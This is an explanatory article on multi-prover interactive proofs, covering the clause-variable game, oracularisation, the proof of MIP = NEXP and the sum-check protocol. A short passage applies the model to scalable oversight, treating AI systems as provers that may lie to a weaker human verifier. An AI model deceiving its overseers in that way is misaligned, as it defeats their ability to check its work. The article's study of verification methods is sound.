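# Multi-prover interactive proofs: MIP = NEXP, MIP* = RE, and checking the answers of several AI systems

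## What a multi-prover proof is

A multi-prover interactive proof is a procedure for checking a claim by questioning several parties, all of whom may be lying. The party that asks the questions, the verifier, is honest but has too little computing power to work out whether the claim is true. The parties that answer, the provers, have unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins to choose its questions, and it can keep the provers from talking to each other once the questioning starts. The range of claims it can check depends heavily on what the provers share, and in the most extreme case includes claims about problems that no algorithm can solve.

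Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced the model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (1988). They compared the verifier to an interrogator facing two suspects who have carefully prepared a joint alibi. If the suspects sit in separate rooms and cannot foresee the questions, the interrogator has some reason to believe an alibi that survives questioning.

Ben-Or and colleagues introduced a second prover for use in cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers already had such proofs for a wide range of claims, but only on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. They knew few candidates for such functions, almost all from number theory. Ben-Or and colleagues replaced the assumption with a physical separation between two provers. In their example, a bank customer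 proves his identity by inserting two cards into a machine that prevents the cards from communicating. They left open whether, secrecy aside, two provers could convince a verifier of anything that one could not.

### The parties and the rules

Babai, and separately Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, proposed proofs by conversation with a single prover slightly earlier, in 1985. *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard example. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for the opposite claim, that no relabelling works.

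A prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic by answering questions. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A lying prover therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent rounds.

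The example has the two properties that every interactive proof needs. Completeness means that honest provers can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no provers can get a false claim accepted, except with a small stated probability called the soundness error. In the 1988 definition, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. Completeness requires only that some honest strategy exist, while soundness must hold against every strategy, including those of provers who know the protocol and have unlimited computing power.

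The exact error thresholds matter little, because a verifier can reduce the error by running a weaker protocol many times in succession. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, requires an error below $2^{-n}$ on either side, where $n$ is the length of the claim. The verifier's total running time must stay polynomial, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

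Multi-prover proofs have one more condition, isolation. Before the questioning, the provers may meet, study the claim and the protocol, agree on a strategy for every possible question, and share a random string of any length. Once the verifier sends the first question, the provers may not send each other messages or see the verifier's exchanges with another prover. The verifier also keeps its coin tosses private, so a prover can learn about them only from the questions it receives.

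Babai and colleagues make this exact by treating each prover as a mathematical function that takes the claim and that prover's conversation so far, and returns its next message. The other prover's conversation is not an input. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that a verifier can check with two provers whatever it can check with any larger fixed number.

### Games and shared random bits

Much of the theory concerns protocols with a single round, in which the verifier sends each of two provers one question, receives one answer from each, and decides. For a fixed claim, such a protocol is a game that the two provers play as a team. Ji and colleagues describe a game by two ingredients: a probability distribution $\mu$, from which the verifier draws a pair of questions $(x,y)$, and a rule $D(x,y,a,b)$, which equals 1 if the verifier accepts the answers $a$ and $b$ to those questions and 0 if it rejects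 them. The value of the game is the highest probability with which the provers can make the verifier accept:

$$\mathrm{val}(G)=\max_{A,B}\;\sum_{x,y}\mu(x,y)\,D\big(x,y,A(x),B(y)\big)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the provers' strategies, two tables that list an answer for every question. Because the provers are isolated, $A$ depends only on $x$ and $B$ only on $y$. This restriction can lower their chance of winning. Suppose the verifier sends each prover the result of a separate coin toss and accepts if the first prover names the result sent to the second. Provers who can talk win every time, while isolated provers win half the time, whatever they agreed beforehand.

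A one-round protocol for a family of claims is a procedure that turns each claim into a game whose value is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false.

The formula leaves out the random bits that the provers may share, and it can afford to. Let $r$ be the shared string, $p(r)$ its probability, and $w(r)$ the chance of acceptance when the provers follow the strategy that $r$ selects. Then

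$$\Pr[\text{accept}]=\sum_r p(r)\,w(r)\;\le\;\max_r w(r)$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Provers who let a coin choose between a strategy that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 80% will win 70%, and they would do better to leave the coin at home. Private coin tosses change nothing either, since one can count them as part of $r$. The argument needs only that $r$ is independent of the verifier's questions.

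Shared bits do not make the provers more persuasive, but the provers in the 1988 protocol need them to keep secrets from the verifier. The argument does not apply to entanglement, a shared quantum state that correlates the provers' measurement results without carrying messages between them, because in general no string $r$ fixes all the answers in advance.

### How hard a claim can be

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how much time or memory it takes to solve them, or by how much effort it takes to check a proof. These classes give a scale of difficulty for describing what a verifier can check, and six of them matter here.

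- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Given a graph and a division of its vertices into two groups, do at least 90% of the edges run between the groups? One counts them.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs, checkable in polynomial time. Can one colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour? A colouring is the proof, and it may be much harder to find than to check.
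- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long the computation takes. An example is whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, a statement about true-or-false variables of the form "for every value of the first there is a value of the second such that, for every value of the third...". A computer can go through all the cases and reuse the same memory each time.
- EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, meaning $2^{p(n)}$ steps for some polynomial $p$. Does a given program stop within $k$ steps, where the question states $k$ in ordinary digits? Running the program settles it, but a number with 50 digits can stand for almost $10^{50}$ steps.
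- NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. The example is three-colouring again, on a graph too big to write down. The input is a small circuit that computes which vertices have an edge between them. If each vertex has a 100-bit name, the graph can have about $10^{30}$ vertices, and a proof has to give a colour to every one.
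- RE contains the problems whose yes-answers a computation can confirm by eventually stopping. The standard example is the halting problem: does a given program ever stop? If it does, someone who runs it will find out in the end. If it does not, no amount of waiting shows this.

Each class contains the one before it. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, implies that P is smaller than EXP. Seiferas, Fischer and Meyer proved that NP is smaller than NEXP. NEXP is smaller than RE, because a computer can solve any NEXP problem by trying all the possible proofs, while Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem. For neighbouring classes below RE, no one has proved that the larger class contains more problems than the smaller one. Theorists know, for instance, that at least one step between P and EXP adds problems, but they don't know which.

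Recent news has not changed this. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms, found by their AI models, for 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. If the algorithms are right, they refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 25-year-old conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but an algorithm can beat that bound and still take far longer than polynomial time. In November the two companies published proofs that the classes VP and VNP differ, which is an algebraic analogue of P differing from NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) explains that neither announcement settles whether P equals NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an external machine check has confirmed Anthropic's algebraic proof, but there is no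 public record of a full independent review of either proof by mathematicians.

### What each arrangement of provers can prove

Three theorems place the classes IP, MIP and MIP* on this scale. IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check with one prover. MIP allows several provers, who cannot communicate and share only random bits. In MIP*, the provers also share entanglement.

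| Provers | What the provers share | Problems the verifier can check | Theorem | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing to share | PSPACE | IP = PSPACE | 1990 |
| Two or more, isolated | Random bits | NEXP | MIP = NEXP | 1991 |
| Two or more, isolated | Random bits and entanglement | RE | MIP* = RE | 2020 |

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan supplied the main technique for the first theorem, and Shamir completed the proof. Babai and colleagues proved the second, and Ji and colleagues the third. Each theorem is an equality, so the verifier can check every problem in the class and none outside it. The verifier in all three rows is a classical computer that runs in polynomial time. In the last row, it can become convinced within time polynomial in the length of a program's text that the program stops, even if the program would run for longer than anyone could wait.

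The second theorem was unexpected, because researchers had suspected that multi-prover proofs could not handle even the claim that a logical formula has no solution, which is far more modest than NEXP. Babai and colleagues also concluded that some problems that provably have no polynomial-time algorithm have proofs that a polynomial-time verifier can check, since NEXP is larger than P. The same conclusion for a single prover would require P to be smaller than PSPACE, which is unproven. Babai and colleagues note that their claim covers only algorithms that do not use randomness, because nobody has ruled out that randomised algorithms could solve everything in NEXP in polynomial time.

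The open problem of 1988 therefore has a conditional answer, which is that a second prover helps if NEXP is larger than PSPACE. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, reports that most theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it. The advantage of entanglement is better established, because NEXP and RE are known to differ.

AI researchers took up the model because people increasingly have to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. They call this problem scalable oversight, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines as reliable supervision even when the task or the model exceeds a human judge's capabilities. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat an AI model as the prover and a human as the verifier. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the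 example of a language model that goes through hundreds of pages of a company's records and returns one bit for each law, indicating whether the company broke it. An expert could check the bits by reading everything, but that is a lot of work for a single training example. Complexity theorists have recently met the problem in their own field. When OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it brought in outside academics to examine the proof, as The Tribune reported in *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the researchers most closely associated with the hypothesis, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. He worries that such models could leave people with little to do except verify what the machines find, according to The News International's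 *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

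## Asking the provers separately and comparing their answers

The simplest two-prover protocol checks a claim in NP, where a short written proof exists and the verifier could simply ask for it. The verifier asks for four bits instead. The claim is that a given 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, meaning that all its conditions can hold at once. Each condition, called a clause, joins three different variables with "or", and some of the variables may carry a "not":

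$$x_1 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor x_7$$

This clause is true unless $x_1$ is false, $x_4$ is true and $x_7$ is false. An assignment gives every variable a value, and a satisfying assignment makes every clause true.

### The clause-variable game

Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, define the game as follows.

1. The verifier picks a clause at random and sends it to prover 1.
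2. The verifier picks one of the three variables in that clause at random and sends it to prover 2.
3. Prover 1 replies with values for all three variables in its clause, and prover 2 replies with a value for its one variable.
4. The verifier accepts if prover 1's values make the clause true and both provers gave the shared variable the same value.

Prover 1 does not know which of its three variables the verifier will check, and prover 2 does not know which clause its variable came from. If the formula is satisfiable, honest provers agree on a satisfying assignment beforehand, answer from it and win every time.

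Now suppose that every assignment violates at least a fraction $e$ of the clauses. Then the provers win with probability at most $1-e/3$. To see why, recall that shared random bits do not help the provers, so we can suppose that each of them answers from a fixed table. Prover 2's table lists one value for every variable, which makes it an assignment, and so it violates at least a fraction $e$ of the clauses. With probability at least $e$, the verifier sends prover 1 one of these clauses. If prover 1 gives the same three values as prover 2's table, the clause is false and the verifier rejects. If prover 1 changes at least one value to make the clause true, there is at least a 1 in 3 chance that the verifier has asked prover 2 about a variable on which the two now differ. Either way the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/3, which gives

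$$\Pr[\text{reject}]\;\ge\; e\cdot\tfrac13 .$$

The provers can reach this bound. Let $e$ be the smallest fraction of clauses that any assignment violates. Both provers answer from the same assignment, which violates only that fraction, except that prover 1 changes one value to satisfy the clause whenever it receives a violated one. The verifier catches them only if it picks a violated clause and then the changed variable, which happens with probability $e/3$. The value of the game is therefore exactly $1-e/3$.

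The bound also implies that if the provers win 99% of the time, prover 2's table must satisfy at least 97% of the clauses. In *Semidefinite programming and computational aspects of entanglement*, Natarajan (2017) describes the game from prover 1's side: prover 1 can choose any values for each clause, but it must match prover 2's values to win.

The bound is weak if $e$ is small. An unsatisfiable formula with $m$ clauses may have an assignment that violates only one of them, and then the value is $1-1/(3m)$. With a million clauses, the verifier would then catch the provers once in three million attempts on average. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, solves this problem. It provides a polynomial-time procedure that turns any claim in NP into a 3-SAT formula. The formula is satisfiable if the claim is true, and if the claim is false, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $c$ of the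 clauses, where $c$ is a constant below 1 that does not depend on the length of the claim. The complexity theorist Håstad starts from such a formula and bounds the provers' chance of winning by $(2+c)/3$, which is the bound above with $e=1-c$.

### Why one prover cannot play both parts

A single prover who sees both questions always wins. Seven of the eight ways to assign values to a clause's three variables make the clause true, so the prover picks one of the seven and repeats the relevant value when asked about the single variable. If the verifier runs the game again with a different clause, the prover can give the same variable the opposite value, because the verifier's test does not compare runs.

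Asking a single prover the questions one at a time does not stop it from cheating. If the verifier asks about the variable first, the prover can give any value, wait for the clause, and then set one of the other two variables to make the clause true. Two provers who can talk to each other can cheat the same way. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) points out that if all the provers see all the messages, the model is no different from one with a single prover. In the clause-variable game, prover 1 only has to learn which of its three variables prover 2 received to win every time.

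The two questions still have to be related. If the verifier picked the clause and the variable independently from a formula with $n$ variables, the variable would appear in the clause with probability only $3/n$, and otherwise the verifier would have nothing to compare. Aaronson and colleagues proved that when every prover gets an independent random question, any polynomial number of provers can prove no more than a single prover who receives one random question. They concluded that the correlation between the questions makes several provers more powerful than one.

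Independent questions can still reduce communication. Aaronson and colleagues apply a version of the PCP theorem to the formula, then send a random set of about $\sqrt n$ clauses to one prover and a random set of about $\sqrt n$ variables to the other. There is a good chance that one of the variables appears in one of the clauses, just as two people in a fairly small group probably share a birthday (the birthday paradox). The messages are only slightly longer than $\sqrt n$ bits, while a full assignment takes $n$ bits.

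Comparing answers would also be useless if the verifier did nothing else. Natarajan alludes to an old story about students and a flat tyre. In the usual telling, the students miss an exam and blame a flat tyre, and the professor puts them in separate rooms and asks each which tyre it was. This works if the students didn't agree on a tyre beforehand. The provers in a multi-prover proof have had unlimited time to prepare, so if the verifier sends both the same variable, they will agree whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Chen and colleagues mention online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, where buyers check one worker's answer against another's. The workers probably don't know each other, so their agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct.

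A graph-colouring protocol in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) shows the same thing. The verifier either asks both provers for the colour of the same vertex and checks that their answers match, or asks them about two vertices joined by an edge, one each, and checks that their answers differ. If the verifier asked only about edges, the provers could pass on every graph by having one always answer "red" and the other always answer "blue". If it asked only about single vertices, both could always answer "red". The clause-variable game combines the two tests in a single pair of questions.

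The game is still in use. Culf and Mastel (2025), in *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems*, call its general form a constraint-variable game. They distinguish it from a constraint-constraint game, in which both provers receive whole constraints and must agree on every variable the two constraints share.

### Eight clauses that cannot all hold

The smallest useful example has three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and all eight clauses that one can form by negating some of them.

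| Clause | The only values of $x$, $y$, $z$ that violate it |
|---|---|
| $x\lor y\lor z$ | false, false, false |
| $x\lor y\lor\lnot z$ | false, false, true |
| $x\lor\lnot y\lor z$ | false, true, false |
| $x\lor\lnot y\lor\lnot z$ | false, true, true |
| $\lnot x\lor y\lor z$ | true, false, false |
| $\lnot x\lor y\lor\lnot z$ | true, false, true |
| $\lnot x\lor\lnot y\lor z$ | true, true, false |
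| $\lnot x\lor\lnot y\lor\lnot z$ | true, true, true |

The right-hand column contains each of the eight possible assignments once. Every assignment therefore violates exactly one clause, so $e=1/8$, and the provers win with probability at most $1-1/24=23/24$.

The following strategy achieves this. Prover 2 answers "true" whichever variable it gets. Prover 1 answers "true, true, true" to the first seven clauses and "false, true, true" to the last. There are 24 equally likely pairs of questions, since each of the eight clauses has three variables, and the provers lose only when prover 1 gets the last clause and prover 2 gets $x$. Prover 1 does better by changing its value for $x$ in the last clause. If it answered "true, true, true" there too, the provers would lose on all three pairs that include that clause and win only 21 times in 24.

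The verifier cannot raise its chance of catching the provers by asking some questions more often than others. The provers can use shared random bits to choose one of the eight assignments and the variable that prover 1 will change when it gets the violated clause. Each of the 24 pairs of questions then has a 1 in 24 chance of exposing them.

No 3-SAT formula limits the provers' chance of winning more than this one does. A random assignment violates any given clause with probability 1/8, so on average it violates an eighth of the clauses, and some assignment does at least as well as the average. So $e$ never exceeds 1/8, and provers can win a single pass of the game with probability at least 23/24 on any formula. The PCP approach can get close to this limit. Culf and Mastel note that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which only slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses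 can be satisfied at once.

### What the verifier learns from one pass

A pass can fail in two ways. If prover 1's values make its own clause false, the verifier can tell from that answer alone that it is bad. If the two provers give different values for the shared variable, they are not both reading from the same assignment, but the verifier cannot tell which of them departed from it. Competent cheats will fail only in the second way, because prover 1 can always find values that make its clause true.

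Either failure discredits the provers, but neither proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. Soundness applies only to false claims and completeness only to honest provers, so dishonest provers can fail even when the claim is true. Babai and colleagues say explicitly that this may happen with large probability.

A successful pass is also weak evidence. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that it faces honest provers with a satisfiable formula, or skilful cheats with the eight clauses above. The honest provers pass for certain and the cheats pass 23 times in 24, so after one successful pass the probability that the provers are honest rises from 50% to

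$$\frac{1}{1+23/24}=\frac{24}{47}\approx 51\%.$$

Repeating the test helps a lot in this case, but less when the formula is nearly satisfiable. If an assignment violates one clause in a million, a thousand passes have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of exposing the provers. The verifier also learns very little about the assignment, because it sees the values of only three variables in each pass and the provers may switch to another satisfying assignment between passes.

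### The second prover makes the first behave like an oracle

An oracle is a black box that answers each question by a fixed function, regardless of what the verifier asked before. A written proof is an oracle, because reading its hundredth bit is the same as asking it "100?" Håstad treats written proofs and oracles as identical. Resetting an AI model before every question would make it nearly an oracle too.

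Cleve and colleagues describe a simple protocol for checking with an oracle that a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. The verifier picks a random clause, asks the oracle for the values of its three variables one after another, and accepts if they make the clause true. The oracle's answers define an assignment, so if every assignment makes at least a fraction $e$ of the clauses false, the verifier accepts with probability at most $1-e$.

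The protocol can fail completely against a prover with a memory. Suppose no two clauses of the formula contain the same three variables. By the third question, the prover can work out which clause the verifier is checking, and it chooses its last answer to make that clause true. It may give the same variable different values on different occasions, which an oracle cannot do.

The clause-variable game fixes this by adding a second prover who gets only one question. Prover 2 has seen no earlier question in the same pass, so its answer can depend only on the one it is asked. It therefore has to act as an oracle, and prover 1 has to answer as that oracle would or risk detection. Cleve and colleagues call this method oracularisation and show that it can fail when the provers share entanglement.

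Fortnow and colleagues showed that the method works for every problem that a randomised polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning an oracle it does not trust. Completeness and soundness are defined as before, with oracles in place of provers. They proved that the problems a verifier can check in this way are exactly those in MIP.

Babai and colleagues give a short proof of one half, that isolated provers can replace an oracle. Suppose the original verifier asks the oracle at most $q$ questions and accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$. The new verifier asks prover 1 all the questions and asks prover 2 one of them, chosen at random. It accepts if the provers agree on that question and the original verifier would have accepted prover 1's answers.

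Let $O$ be the oracle that answers as prover 2 would. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the verifier's coin tosses are such that it would reject $O$. In these cases, prover 1 can give the same answers as $O$ throughout, and then the verifier rejects. Or it can give a different answer to at least one question, and then the verifier has at least a 1 in $q$ chance of having picked that question for prover 2. Hence

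$$\Pr[\text{accept}]\;\le\;1-\frac{1-\delta}{q}.$$

For 3-SAT, $q=3$ and $\delta=1-e$, which gives $1-e/3$ again. The division by $q$ comes from using provers in place of an oracle. The verifier can make up for it by running the test many times in succession, and Babai and colleagues remark that the provers may even talk to each other between runs, as long as they are kept apart during each one.

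Fortnow and colleagues' own proof instead increases the number of provers. For a claim of length $n$ and a verifier that runs for $n^k$ steps, it uses $4n^{k+1}$ provers, arranged in a random order. The verifier puts each oracle question to the next $n$ provers in line and rejects unless they all agree. The proof compares their answers with those of an oracle that answers every question as the majority of the provers would. An answer that differs from this oracle's can get through only if $n$ provers in a row belong to the minority on that question, which happens with probability at most $(2/3)^n$.

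For $n=50$ and $k=1$, this uses 10,000 provers and accepts a false claim less than once in ten million runs. The two-prover test needs about 800 runs to reach the same error rate, because each run detects a false claim with a probability of only about 1 in 50.

The other half of the theorem is that an oracle can replace isolated provers. Whenever the original verifier would send a message to a prover, the new verifier asks the oracle what that prover would reply. The question must include everything the reply may depend on: the prover's number, the message's number, and all the messages that prover has received so far. An oracle that lists honest provers' replies convinces the verifier just as well as the provers would. If an oracle could get a false claim accepted, the provers could do the same by using it as their joint strategy.

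In this construction, the form of the questions isolates the provers from one another. A question about prover 3 contains none of the verifier's messages to prover 5, so the oracle's answer cannot depend on them.

### Why two provers are as good as many

Ben-Or and colleagues showed that two provers can replace any larger fixed number. The two halves together explain this result, because an oracle can replace the many provers and two provers can then replace the oracle. The argument in Babai and colleagues also works when the number of provers grows polynomially with the length of the claim. A polynomial-time verifier could not use more provers than that, since it would not have time to write to them all.

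For single-round protocols, the lecture notes *Probabilistic Games* give a direct version. The new verifier sends prover 1 the questions for all $k$ original provers, and prover 1 answers them all. The verifier then picks one of the original provers at random and sends prover 2 only that prover's question and number. It accepts if the original verifier would have accepted prover 1's answers and prover 2's answer matches the one prover 1 gave for that original prover.

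Although prover 1 now sees every question, prover 2's answers still define a strategy for $k$ provers who each see only their own question. If the original verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $s$, this strategy loses with probability at least $1-s$. Whenever it would lose, prover 1 has to change at least one of its answers to satisfy the original verifier. The argument for oracles then carries over, with $k$ in place of $q$, and bounds the chance of acceptance by $1-(1-s)/k$. With five provers and $s=1/3$, this bound is 13/15, or about 87%. Two provers can therefore replace five, but the verifier has to question them more times to be equally sure.

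The reduction matters mainly because it lets the proof be an oracle, which can hold far more answers than anyone could write down. Babai and colleagues describe the oracle as a very long proof that the verifier can check rapidly. They attribute the apparent jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the oracle's answers being fixed in advance, whereas a single prover can adapt its answers as it goes.

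## Checking an exponentially long proof: why MIP = NEXP

An oracle can hold an exponentially long table of answers, but a polynomial-time verifier can look up only a small fraction of them. MIP = NEXP means that this is enough to check every claim in NEXP, and that isolated provers cannot help the verifier check claims outside NEXP. The second part is much easier to prove, so it comes first.

### Why isolated provers cannot go beyond NEXP

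Fortnow and colleagues proved the upper limit. If the verifier in a multi-prover protocol runs for at most $p(n)$ steps on a claim of length $n$, it can toss at most $p(n)$ coins and exchange at most $p(n)$ bits with each prover. A prover's strategy is therefore a table with exponentially many rows, which lists a reply for every conversation of up to $p(n)$ bits.

A nondeterministic machine is a computer that may guess a proof and then only has to check it. It can decide whether the claim is true as follows.

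1. It guesses the strategy tables of all the provers.
2. It runs the verifier against these tables once for every possible sequence of coin tosses, at most $2^{p(n)}$ of them.
3. It accepts if the verifier accepted in more than half of the runs.

The honest provers' tables pass if the claim is true, and by soundness no tables pass if it is false. The whole procedure takes exponential time, so it is within NEXP.

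With a single prover, the machine needs only polynomial memory, because it can work out the best reply to each conversation separately and reuse the same memory for the next one. Babai and colleagues remark that this argument fails for several provers. Each prover sees only its own conversation, so its reply has to be good on average over everything the verifier may have asked the others, and the best choice depends on the other provers' whole tables.

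### A formula too long to write down

The harder direction requires a protocol for every problem in NEXP. A protocol for one NEXP-complete problem is enough, because every other problem in NEXP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Babai and colleagues chose the satisfiability of exponentially long 3-SAT formulas.

We can build such a formula from a machine that guesses a proof and checks it in exponential time. We write a run of the machine as a grid, with a row for the contents of its memory at each step. The 3-SAT formula encodes two conditions: each row follows from the one above, and the last row is accepting. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some guess makes the machine accept.

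The formula is exponentially long, but each variable can have a name of $s$ bits, where $s$ grows only polynomially with the length of the claim. Because the same rules apply all over the grid, a short program can tell whether a clause belongs to the formula, given the names of its three variables and whether each carries a "not".

An assignment is now a function $A$ that takes an $s$-bit name and returns 0 (false) or 1 (true). For $s=100$ it has about $10^{30}$ values. Babai and colleagues convert the short program into a Boolean formula $B$ of polynomial length, and the claim becomes that some function $A$ makes

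$$B(w,a_1,a_2,a_3),\qquad a_i=A(b_i),$$

true for every string $w$ of $m$ bits. Each $w$ has four parts. Three of them, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, name variables, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the values that $A$ gives to these variables. The fourth part contains the three signs and a purported record of the program's run. $B$ is true if $A$ satisfies the clause, or if the record does not show that the clause belongs to the formula. Babai and colleagues call this problem oracle-3-satisfiability.

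The function $A$ therefore has to meet $2^m$ conditions. It may violate only one of them, and checking a few at random would almost certainly miss it. The PCP theorem had not yet been proved in 1990, and its proof grew out of the protocol described here.

### Turning logic into polynomials

Arithmetisation rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial. With 0 for false and 1 for true, three rules are enough:

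| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| not $x$ | $1-x$ |
| $x$ and $y$ | $xy$ |
| $x$ or $y$ | $x+y-xy$ |

The rule for "or" follows from the other two, since "$x$ or $y$" means that $x$ and $y$ are not both false, and $1-(1-x)(1-y)=x+y-xy$. The polynomial agrees with the formula whenever the variables are 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate it at other numbers, such as 5 and 10, where the formula is undefined. The conversion takes linear time, and the degree of the polynomial is smaller than the length of the formula. The conversion requires the formula itself, so it does not work for a claim that depends on a black box.

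Let $f$ be the polynomial for "not $B$". It is 0 where a condition holds and 1 where $A$ violates it. All $2^m$ conditions hold exactly when

$$\sum_{w\in\{0,1\}^m} f\big(w,A(b_1),A(b_2),A(b_3)\big)^2=0,$$

because a sum of squares of ordinary numbers is zero only if every term is zero. Babai and colleagues add a further square, $\big(A(b_1)(A(b_1)-1)\big)^2$, to each term. It prevents the provers from using values of $A$ other than 0 and 1.

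The whole claim is now a single equation. Doing the arithmetic in a finite field is convenient because the numbers cannot grow. The simplest example consists of the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for a prime $p$, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by $p$. But in a finite field, nonzero squares can add up to zero. With $p=101$, for example, $1^2+10^2=101=0$. *Non-Locality and Zero-Knowledge MIPs* (2019) gives a compact version of the protocol that still uses the sum of squares over a finite field, so that version needs a correction at this point.

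Babai and colleagues supply one. Let $g(w)$ be the quantity that should vanish for every $w$. The verifier picks a random field element $\alpha$, and the prover has to show that

$$\sum_{w\in\{0,1\}^m} g(w)\,\alpha^{w}=0,$$

where the exponent reads the bits of $w$ as a binary number. If even one $g(w)$ is not zero, the left-hand side is a non-zero polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree less than $2^m$, so it has fewer than $2^m$ roots. In a field with more than $2^{m+1}$ elements, the verifier therefore picks a root with probability less than 1/2. Such a field is huge, but each element takes only slightly more than $m$ bits to write down. The factor $\alpha^w$ does no harm either, since it equals

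$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\Big(1+\big(\alpha^{2^i}-1\big)w_i\Big),$$

which is a polynomial of degree 1 in each bit $w_i$. The conditions $A(b)(A(b)-1)=0$, which no longer have squares to protect them, go through the same check.

### Extending the assignment beyond 0 and 1

The verifier cannot add up $2^m$ terms, so it asks a prover for the sum and checks it with a protocol that ends by evaluating one term at a random point. The point's coordinates are drawn from the field and are almost never 0 or 1. The assignment $A$ has no values at such points, so the provers have to extend it.

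They use the multilinear extension, a polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1:

$$\tilde A(x_1,\dots,x_s)=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^s}A(b)\prod_{i=1}^{s}\ell_{b_i}(x_i),\qquad \ell_1(x)=x,\quad \ell_0(x)=1-x.$$

At any point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, every product is zero except the one for that point, so $\tilde A$ and $A$ agree there. No other multilinear polynomial has the same values at all of these points.

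For example, take a formula with four variables, named 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the assignment makes the first false and the other three true. Then

$$\tilde A(x,y)=(1-x)y+x(1-y)+xy=x+y-xy,$$

which is the polynomial for "or" again. Over the field of 101 elements, the table of four values has become a table of $101^2=10{,}201$ values.

The longer table makes small differences easy to find. If the assignment also made the variable 11 false, the extension would change by $xy$, which is zero only when $x$ or $y$ is zero. That happens at 201 of the 10,201 points, so the two extensions differ at 98% of all points, although the assignments differ in only one value out of four. In general, a lemma of Schwartz implies that two different multilinear polynomials in $s$ variables agree on at most a fraction $s/|\mathbb F|$ of the points, where $|\mathbb F|$ is the size of the field. A liar who changes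 one value out of $10^{30}$ has to change almost the entire table.

*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describes the method in two steps. The prover supplies a low-degree extension of the NEXP proof, then proves a statement about a sum.

### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented the protocol for checking the sum. Let $h$ be a polynomial in $m$ variables, with degree at most $d$ in each. The prover claims that the values of $h$ at the $2^m$ points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 add up to $c$.

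1. The prover leaves the first variable free, sums over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial $g_1(X)$, which has only one variable.
2. The verifier checks that $g_1$ has degree at most $d$ and that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=c$. It then picks a random field element $r_1$, called a challenge, and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover now has to show that the sum over the remaining variables, with the first fixed at $r_1$, equals $g_1(r_1)$. They deal with the second variable in the same way, then the third, and so on.
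4. After the last challenge, no sum is left. The verifier evaluates $h(r_1,\dots,r_m)$ and accepts if it equals $g_m(r_m)$.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long.

Take $h(x,y)=x+y-xy$ over the field of 101 elements. Its values at the four points are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the true sum is 3. An honest prover's first message is

$$g_1(X)=h(X,0)+h(X,1)=X+1.$$

The table follows this prover and another who claims that the sum is 4. The verifier's challenges are 5 and 10 in both cases.

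| Step | Prover who claims 3 | Prover who claims 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | $X+1$ | $2X+1$ |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | $1+2=3$ | $1+3=4$ |
| Its value at the challenge 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second message | $5-4Y$ | $5+Y$ |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | $5+1=6$ | $5+6=11$ |
| Its value at the challenge 10 | $5-40=-35=66$ | 15 |
| The verifier's own value, $h(5,10)$ | 66 | 66 |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

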